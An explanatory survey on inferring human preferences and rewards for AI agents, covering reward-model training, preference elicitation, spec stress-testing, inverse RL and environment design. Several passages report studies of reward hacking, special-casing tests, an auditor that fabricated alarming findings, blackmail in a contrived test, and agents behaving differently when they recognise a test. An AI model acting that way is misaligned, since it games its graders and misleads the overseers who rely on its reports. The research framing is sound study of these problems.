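If the pool contains no pairs of short, correct answers and long, wrong ones, no selection rule can select them. Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, creates new pairs instead. A language model lists the traits that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an existing answer to improve or worsen one trait while changing as little else as possible. If the rewrite adds an error to a correct answer, the original should be preferred, so nobody has to label the pair.

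Rewriting an answer to change one trait often changes others. A more complete answer is usually longer too, so the reward model may still confuse length with completeness. Crome therefore also trains the model on pairs of answers placed under an unrelated question and labeled as ties. For example, a long, correct answer and a short, wrong one about the capital of France might appear under a question about baking bread. Neither answers that question, so the reward model should not score the longer one higher. The training penalty for a tie is 1.55 when the scores differ by 3 points and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when they are equal, so training pushes the two scores together.

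Crome then keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, which is a form of active selection. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new answers. Reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly reached 81.2% accuracy on a standard benchmark with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, and 87.8% with Crome. Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's average advantage over the earlier method ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points. The largest gains were mostly on safety questions, but Crome did worse on the hardest chat questions in three of the six cases.

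Every version of Crome that included some kind of tie did better than a version trained only on improved and worsened answers. Srivastava and colleagues did not compare their filtered pairs with the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

Crome uses a language model to list the traits that matter, so it doesn't need a list of misleading traits, which nobody could complete. But the language model may leave out a trait the user cares about, such as brevity, and the ties will teach the reward model to ignore it. In that case, the constructed pairs resolve the ambiguity in favor of the language model's idea of quality rather than the user's.

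### Asking users about their preferences

A general idea of quality can't resolve ambiguities about what a particular person wants. For example, someone who says they enjoy reading about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people to find out what they wanted. Depending on the version of the method, it invented examples for them to judge, or asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions. It chose questions without a formula, following a prompt to ask something informative and easy to answer.

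In the study, 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. They then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's answers. In most settings, questioning people worked better than asking them to write a paragraph about their preferences. For article recommendations, it also did significantly better than having people label random articles or a deliberately varied selection.

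In the email task, an invented edge case can reveal more than a description. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Like the engineer who forgot overnight flights, this person had not thought of the exception until it appeared. The questions did not seem to change what people wanted, since those who answered them later made similar judgments to people who had only written a description.

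Newer systems try to choose questions more systematically. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses Bayesian methods to choose questions for users the system knows nothing about yet. Its baseline is a language model prompted to ask one easy question at a time, such as how much detail the user would like on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot carrying coffee tells people which part of its reward it is uncertain about, such as the distance to a laptop, before they answer ten comparisons about that part.

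A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. For *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers wrote questions about unstated preferences for six scenarios, each with three smaller decisions. Two of the researchers rated whether each question could affect the recommendation, and the team kept the best question for each decision. Participants answered questions about two of the decisions but not the third. This design lets the researchers compare an assistant that ignores an answer with one that goes wrong on something it never asked about.

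Questions also take the user's time and patience. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants in the United States most often preferred a direct answer to either of two kinds of follow-up question. They were more open to questions when someone wanted advice about a dilemma or help with creative work. An assistant that asks whenever it is uncertain would probably annoy people, so a selection rule for everyday use needs a penalty for asking, like the one in *Asking Easy Questions*.

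### Finding gaps in a written specification

Companies also describe the intended behavior in a *specification*, a document of principles and rules that guides training. Like two rewards, two principles can agree in ordinary conversations and conflict in unusual ones. ImpossibleBench created such conflicts between a coding task's description and its tests. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts among general principles.

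The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models wrote user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, plus versions in which the user clearly favors one side. Removing refusals and incomplete results left more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs.

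Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. For each value, a language model scored every response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The disagreement on a scenario is the standard deviation of the scores for one value or the other, whichever is larger. The threshold for further study was 1.5, which is the disagreement if half the responses score 6 and the other half 3.

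The researchers then used three language models to judge whether responses from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. They compared 1,000 random scenarios with 1,000 on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

| Majority verdict of the judges | Random scenarios | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five responses comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| None of the five clearly complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

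The second row is more interesting. When five models respond very differently, it is unsurprising that at least one breaks a rule, but if none clearly complies, the specification itself may be at fault. In some scenarios, for example, providing information could be dangerous, while refusing would violate the principle of assuming good intentions. Selecting scenarios by disagreement found such cases 4.6 times as often as random selection.

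The judges also often disagreed with each other, with any two giving the same verdict about 70% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. One judge (o3) found no false statements in the curriculum, while another (Claude Sonnet 4) considered the omission itself a failure of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues treat such splits as evidence that the wording is unclear. That is reasonable in this example, but some splits may be mistakes by the judges.

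Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake that they all share. For example, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers read the specification as permitting it. And when the method finds a scenario that the specification doesn't settle, someone at the company still has to decide what the model should do.

### Inferring a reward from a model's answers

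Researchers can also apply IRL to a language model by treating its answers as demonstrations and inferring what reward would explain them. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this on models whose reward they knew. They trained a language model to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they paired the trained model's continuation with one from the original model. Instead of having people label the pairs, they assumed that the trained model's continuation was better under the reward to be inferred.

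The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal representation of the text. The method keeps a posterior over the weights instead of a single best set. It measures the remaining ambiguity by the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the region of plausible weights shrinks. The data arrive in five equal rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

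With a model of about a billion parameters, the measure was −196 after one round and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). Bou and colleagues conclude that the rounds remove ambiguity that accuracy doesn't measure. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If both versions used the same data, the difference must come from approximations in the calculation. If the single round used only a fifth of the data, the difference may simply reflect the extra data in the five-round version.

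The approximation also treats the weights as independent. In the example of correctness and length, suppose each weight starts with a variance of 1, and the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The difference is then exactly as uncertain as before, but an approximation that ignores the correlation between the weights can give each weight a variance of 0.01, as if the data had determined both. The measure can therefore fall a long way even when the data haven't resolved the ambiguity between correlated traits.

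Training on the inferred rewards gives better evidence that the later rounds helped. When the researchers trained the original model on the first-round reward, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did. The posterior also helped detect unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the inferred reward's uncertainty distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing would score 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

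The researchers divided the data into five parts, one for each round, without targeting cases where the learned reward was still uncertain. They suggest choosing data by uncertainty in future work. In the toxicity task, this could mean looking for prompts where a harmless answer needs an offensive word, such as a question about the meaning of a slur. Answers to these prompts could help distinguish a reward for avoiding toxic content from a reward for avoiding certain words.

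*rePIRL* (2026) infers a separate reward for every *token* (a word or part of a word) in an expert's written reasoning. The dynamics are always the same, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Changing the prompt therefore can't rule out potential shaping, such as adding 5 points for writing "let me check" and taking them away at the next token. Such shaping could do harm if developers reused the reward for an agent whose actions have other consequences.

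### Agents that act over many steps

There is much less evidence about agents that use tools. An agent's choice of action depends partly on what it expects to happen next, whereas a comparison of two answers involves no dynamics. Researchers have begun to infer rewards from tool-using agents' runs, mostly in simplified settings.

*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reduces an agent's work to a small decision problem and learns a reward from a ranking of earlier runs. The reward only has to account for the ranking, so the method doesn't assume that any run was optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't assume this either. One of its tests uses artificial arithmetic tasks, in which a language model has to call tools such as "add" and "divide" in the right order. Arithmetic is useful because researchers can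 generate the correct sequence of calls, but it provides little evidence about goals that are open to interpretation.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much an agent values each state from the actions it takes. The states are described by the agent's internal activity, and the inference is done separately for activity before and after the agent reasons about its next move. The method looks one step ahead, so the probability of an action depends only on the state it leads to.

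This keeps the calculation simple, but it mixes what the agent wants with what it expects. Suppose an agent always opens a folder because the file it needs is inside. The method will give the open folder a high value. If a designer moves the file, an agent with the same goal will ignore the folder, and the inferred value will be wrong. Moving the file would also show that the agent wanted the file and not the folder. But all three methods fit a reward to existing runs and don't choose new tasks to separate the explanations.

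## Whether the methods can scale to open-ended agents

A designer can list the possible goals in a maze and work out the best route to each. A language-model agent that writes code, browses the web and sends email could have learned a far wider range of goals. The methods described so far need a list of candidate rewards that includes the intended one, environments that cover the situations the agent will face in deployment, and a way to predict behavior under each candidate. Language models help with all three. The methods also need a person who can do or judge the task, and training that makes the agent pursue the reward the learner has found. These two are probably harder to get for language-model agents than for agents in mazes.

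### Listing the possible rewards

Larian and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They have in mind something like a service robot that must reach a target quickly and avoid hazards in several different buildings. But for an open-ended task like "tidy up my files", nobody could write down all the features that matter.

A language model can list many of the possible readings of a person's request, because its training data contain a great deal about what people ask for and what annoys them afterwards. It might suggest that the person wants to delete exact duplicates, delete old versions too, or only sort everything into folders. The designer can then build a folder where these readings require different actions, such as one with two versions of a contract where only the older version is signed.

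Such prior knowledge reduces the number of demonstrations needed. To tell 1,000 equally likely rewards apart, a learner needs about 10 bits of information. A demonstrator who picks the better of two options 95% of the time provides at most 0.71 bits per choice, so the learner needs at least 14 choices on average. If a language model can narrow the 1,000 rewards to four, the learner needs only 2 bits, or about three choices.

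But if the intended reward isn't one of the four, no number of demonstrations will bring it back, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. A partial safeguard is to add a candidate called "something else", which treats every action as equally likely. Say it starts at 10%, there are four possible actions, and the person takes one to which all the listed candidates give a probability of 1%. The posterior for "something else" is then

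(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.74

and the learner knows that it should look for more candidates. The safeguard fails when the unlisted reward leads to the same behavior as a listed one in every environment the designer has thought of.

Lists of the goals an agent may have learned are incomplete too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking AI plausible should also take seriously several similar motivations, which carry different risks. For example, an agent could care about its score on the current task or about being the version its developers keep. A test that distinguishes the first motive from the intended goal may not do so for the second.

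### Generating environments in bulk

In a maze, moving an obstacle is enough to create a new environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that in open-ended settings, a different car, location or time of day also counts as a new environment. When environments are hard to build, their learner can choose from a few new ones each round, so the designer doesn't have to build the whole set in advance. They also explain that drawing environments at random is more acceptable in ordinary reinforcement learning than in learning from human demonstrations, because a program can easily act in thousands of useless environments, while a person's time is expensive.

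Language models make it easy to write tasks in large numbers. In the study of written specifications by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, models generated more than 410,000 scenarios. But each was a single request to a chatbot, and an agent also needs files, tools and actions that have consequences. ImpossibleBench provides these by altering existing software tasks, so it covers only the kinds of task that already existed. Learned simulators have a similar limit. The one that Rahtz, Varma and colleagues used needed 160 hours of human exploration to cover a few simple arenas.

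The validity of generated tasks is a bigger problem than their number. About one in six of the altered SWE-bench tasks was faulty despite the designers' checks. Selecting informative tasks can raise the share of faulty ones, because a fault may accidentally make candidate rewards appear to lead to different behavior. For example, a pool of 10,000 generated tasks might contain 100 that really distinguish the candidates. If one task in six is broken and a tenth of the broken ones appear to distinguish the candidates, a designer who picks every task that looks informative would get 100 good tasks and 167 broken ones.

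Some systems already select scenarios for what they reveal about a model, rather than about a person. Zhang and colleagues selected scenarios on which models disagreed. Other researchers train an *auditor*, a language model that investigates another model for unwanted behavior over many turns. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) wrote a hidden behavior into the target model's standing instructions and rewarded the auditor for a good investigation. This amounts to training an environment designer, since the auditor must find situations in which the hidden behavior shows.

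The trained auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with Opus 4.6's 13.1, even though realism was not a separate training target. Both realism scores are low if the scale runs to 100, as the other scores suggest.

None of these systems chooses tasks based on how much a person's response would reveal about what the person wants. Adding that step looks feasible. The designer would generate many tasks, predict how a person would respond to each under every candidate reward, and keep those where the predictions differ. Making the predictions would take the most computation.

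### Predicting behavior without hundreds of training runs

ED-AIRL predicts behavior by training on the order of |T|m² agents, where |T| is the number of environments and m is the number of rounds. With 20 environments and five rounds, that is 20 × 5² = 500 training runs. Counting the runs individually, as for the control tasks, gives 280, because the early rounds have few candidates.

One machine can handle a few hundred training runs for a simulated robot, but a language-model agent takes far more compute to train. A modest reinforcement-learning run might have 200 updates, each based on 64 tasks that the agent attempts eight times. That is 102,400 attempts, each of which may involve dozens of steps with a browser or a code editor. Five hundred such runs would take about 51 million attempts. Only runs within the same round can happen in parallel, because each round depends on the demonstration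 from the previous one.

A well-funded developer can carry out several hundred training runs over a whole project. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, plots results from 318 post-training runs (training that follows the initial training on large amounts of text). But a developer can't repeat that many runs every time it wants to choose five tasks, so it needs a way to predict behavior that takes less compute.

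| Method | Attempts needed for 20 environments and five rounds |
|---|---|
| Train an agent for every prediction | 51,200,000 |
| Prompt a model to act on each candidate reward, 10 attempts per prediction | 5,000 |
| Make 64 attempts per environment and re-score them under every candidate | 1,280 |

A designer can use a prompted model as a stand-in for a trained agent, for instance by telling it to care only about whether the unit tests pass, and watch what it does. Prompting is about 10,000 times cheaper than training. Rosu and Wang's results are some evidence that such stand-ins are useful. Their auditor practiced on targets prompted to have a hidden behavior, and its skill carried over to harder targets trained to have one. Still, a prompted model acts out a prediction of how such an agent would behave, which could be a caricature. It may also keep behaviors from its own training, such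 as pointing out that a test looks wrong.

In re-scoring, the model attempts each task 64 times without special instructions, and for each candidate reward the designer takes the highest-scoring attempt as the prediction. The designer can reuse the same attempts for new candidates. However, re-scoring can miss rare behavior. If an exploit appears in one attempt in 1,000, there is only a 6% chance that 64 attempts will include it, whereas a training run with 100,000 attempts would encounter it about 100 times and reinforce it each time. Both substitutes are therefore better at predicting ordinary differences between goals than at predicting what an agent will do after extensive training toward one of them.

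A designer can also fine-tune copies of a model, as Højmark and colleagues did when they made 144 copies of o3 with different beliefs about graders and users. Fine-tuning takes more compute than prompting but much less than repeating the original training.

The Beam report offers a way to predict the effect of reinforcement learning from measurements made before it starts. The training method has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces an attempt according to its *advantage*, which is how far its score lies above the average of the group. For a behavior that appears in a share π of the attempts and has an average advantage Ā, each batch of training raises the logarithm of its weight by

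κη × π × Ā

where κη is a single constant for the training recipe. A behavior in 10% of attempts with an average advantage of 0.5 therefore gains as much per batch as one in 50% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1. According to the report, combining starting share and advantage predicted how behaviors changed more accurately than the starting share alone.

The formula applies to behavior that already occurs, so a designer can't use it to anticipate an exploit that hasn't yet appeared in any attempt. It also predicts the agent's behavior, but a designer who wants informative demonstrations has to predict how a person will behave. The designer could prompt a language model to act as a person with each candidate reward, but that model of human behavior might also be wrong.

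### People who can do or judge the task

The person in a maze experiment may misread an unusual layout, but can at least recognize the goal on arrival. Someone judging a change to thousands of lines of code or a new mathematical argument may not be able to tell whether it is correct. If a flaw is hard to see, most judges will miss it and rate the work too highly. More judgments then make the learner more confident in a reward for work that only looks right, as with the coin level that most players misread.

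Environment design has an advantage here because a task that separates two goals can be easier than the agent's real work. A designer can use a ten-line program to find out whether a person would rather have the agent report a failing test or change the code just to make it pass. Similarly, the level with the coin on the left is no harder than an ordinary one. Easy tasks can reveal any part of the reward that comes up in them, but not preferences that matter only in hard tasks, such as how much unexplained complexity the person would accept in exchange for a faster program. A finished agent may also behave differently in easy tasks used to test it because it recognizes the test.

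People can get help from other models, but those models need checking too. Rosu and Wang first trained their auditor model with two simple rewards, one of which scored how concerning its findings were. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. The researchers also had to include targets with no hidden behaviors to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. They could do all this because they had planted the hidden behaviors themselves and so knew the right answers, which would not be available to a model judging work that no person understands.

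An agent can also behave well for a bad reason that someone judging only its behavior would miss. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward hacking*, which means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward, from *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. An agent might notice that it could special-case the unit tests, decide that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly. That agent is seeking reward without hacking it. A judge who sees only the finished code would correctly approve it without learning why the agent wrote it that way.

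### The right reward does not guarantee the right agent

All the results about identifying a reward cover only how the learner finds out what the person wants. Someone still has to train an agent to pursue it, and in CoinRun this training failed even though the reward was correct.

The *Price equation*, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes one way this happens. Applied to training, it relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and how strongly training reinforces each output. A trait can therefore become more common even if it isn't rewarded directly. Suppose a model answers confidently half the time, and its confident answers are correct 70% of the time and its hesitant ones 50%. Rewarding only correct answers will then also reinforce confidence.

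*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a small artificial policy, with a reward that depends only on the quality of an action. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common and one that correlated negatively became rarer, and both changes closely followed the equation. A trait that no action displayed could not change.

This is a reason to include training tasks that separate the intended goal from traits that usually accompany it. If the developer adds questions on which confident answers are wrong as often as hesitant ones, confidence becomes less correlated with reward, and training pushes the model toward it less. Moving the coin in a few percent of CoinRun levels worked the same way. However, the developer has to know or guess which trait to separate from the reward, and a model's output has too many traits to list.

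Removing the training examples that show an unwanted trait doesn't always remove the trait. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a model through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model (the *teacher*). In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two unwanted traits of a Gemini model, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to its teacher. Filtering out the examples that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. So developers may fail to train away a trait even when they know exactly what they don't want. The finding is also encouraging, because once one model has a good trait, it seems fairly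 easy to pass on to later models.

More direct evidence for optimism comes from OpenAI, which trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behavior, including in domains outside the training, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This suggests developers don't have to build a task for every situation in which a goal matters. But benchmarks measure behavior, so an agent that has learned what graders like would also do well on many of them.

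### Why varied training can favor seeking reward

More varied training would not by itself close the rest of the gap, because it can't rule out the goal of earning reward, which fits every task in training. It does help against wrong goals such as running right, which are less likely to fit a thousand different tasks than ten similar ones.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

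An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explains the intuition with a toy model. In each attempt, the agent either reasons about what will earn reward or relies on a habit specific to that environment. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually become equally good at the task. Some of what the agent learns in one environment also transfers to others. A habit such as running right transfers poorly, while reasoning about what the grader will reward may transfer well.

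A simplified version with invented numbers shows why variety matters. The agent makes 10,000 attempts in total. Reward-seeking succeeds 80% of the time in every environment. A local habit's success rate starts at 50% and climbs steadily to 80% over 500 attempts in its own environment. At first, one attempt in 10,000 involves reward-seeking, and the log-odds of reward-seeking rise by 0.005 for every extra success it would bring.

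| | One environment | 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in each environment | 10,000 | 100 |
| Attempts in which reward-seeking does better than the habit | 500 | 10,000 |
| Its average lead in those attempts | 15 points | 27 points |
| Extra successes | 75 | 2,700 |
| Final share of reward-seeking, with full transfer | 0.015% | 99% |
| Final share of reward-seeking, with no transfer | 0.015% | 0.011% |

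In one environment, the habit catches up with reward-seeking early in training. When the same amount of computation is spread across 100 environments, no habit gets enough practice to catch up, so reward-seeking keeps its lead throughout training.

The last row shows how much the final share depends on transfer. Without transfer, reward-seeking has to grow separately in each environment, and variety slightly reduces its share. If half of each gain transferred to the other environments, the final share would be about 8%. The example also leaves out the factor π in the Beam formula, which would make such a rare strategy spread much more slowly at first.

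In the full toy model, making reward-seeking rarer at the start means it needs more environments to take over, but doesn't rule out a takeover. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously. The model assumes, for example, that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. One commenter objects that the model leaves out the cost of learning each skill. Another point in the comments, that arithmetic also works across many environments but isn't reward-seeking, matters more for environment design. The same is true of reading instructions carefully or working out what the user needs. Varied environments favor general strategies, which may include the intended one.

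The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, and they cite earlier work in which reasoning about graders also increased over the same training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two training runs may have differed in length, variety or the quality of their graders. Testing the prediction would require changing the variety of the tasks while holding computation constant, which neither experiment did.

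### Adding goal-separating tasks to training

Even if the prediction is right, adding a few goal-separating tasks increases variety too little to encourage reward-seeking much. In the example, going from 100 environments to 105 reduces the practice in each from 100 attempts to 95 and raises the average lead of reward-seeking from 27.0 to 27.1 points.

More importantly, the choice of levels affects which strategies survive training. Training on CoinRun levels with the coin on the left removes "go right", which fails there, but doesn't distinguish between "get the coin" and "do whatever earns reward", which both succeed. As long as those two strategies earn the same reward and improve equally quickly, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If, before training, an agent is 100 times as likely to try for the coin as to reason about reward, it will still be 100 times as likely afterwards.

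Grading errors change that ratio. Suppose graders reward the wrong behavior in 2% of attempts, and only the reward-seeking strategy exploits these errors. With the same learning rate as before, 10,000 attempts multiply the odds in favor of reward-seeking by 2.7, and 100,000 attempts multiply them by about 22,000, which would more than cancel the starting advantage of 100 to 1. Faulty tasks can teach the agent to look for faults when they are used in training, whereas in a test set they only make a measurement less accurate. A developer who generates thousands of goal-separating tasks should therefore probably discard any whose grading is doubtful, even if that means keeping far fewer.

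Safety training that consists only of chat-style prompts can leave a model well behaved in chats but misaligned in agentic tasks. More diverse training is one of the known remedies, so cutting variety to avoid reward-seeking would bring this problem back. A better option may be to change the model's behavior before reinforcement learning begins. The Beam report found that a model's behavior after supervised fine-tuning helps predict its behavior after reinforcement learning, although how often each behavior appears can change dramatically. If the model already uses the intended strategy often and competently before reinforcement learning, reasoning about the grader has less of an advantage over it.

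A designer can use a task whose grader is known to be wrong to distinguish an agent with the intended goal from one that seeks reward. The designer can't train on the task with that grader, because every high score would reinforce the behavior the test is meant to detect. Correcting the grader makes the task safe to train on, but then both goals lead to the same behavior again. The designer has to keep these tasks for testing or, as Højmark and colleagues did, change what the agent believes about its grader.
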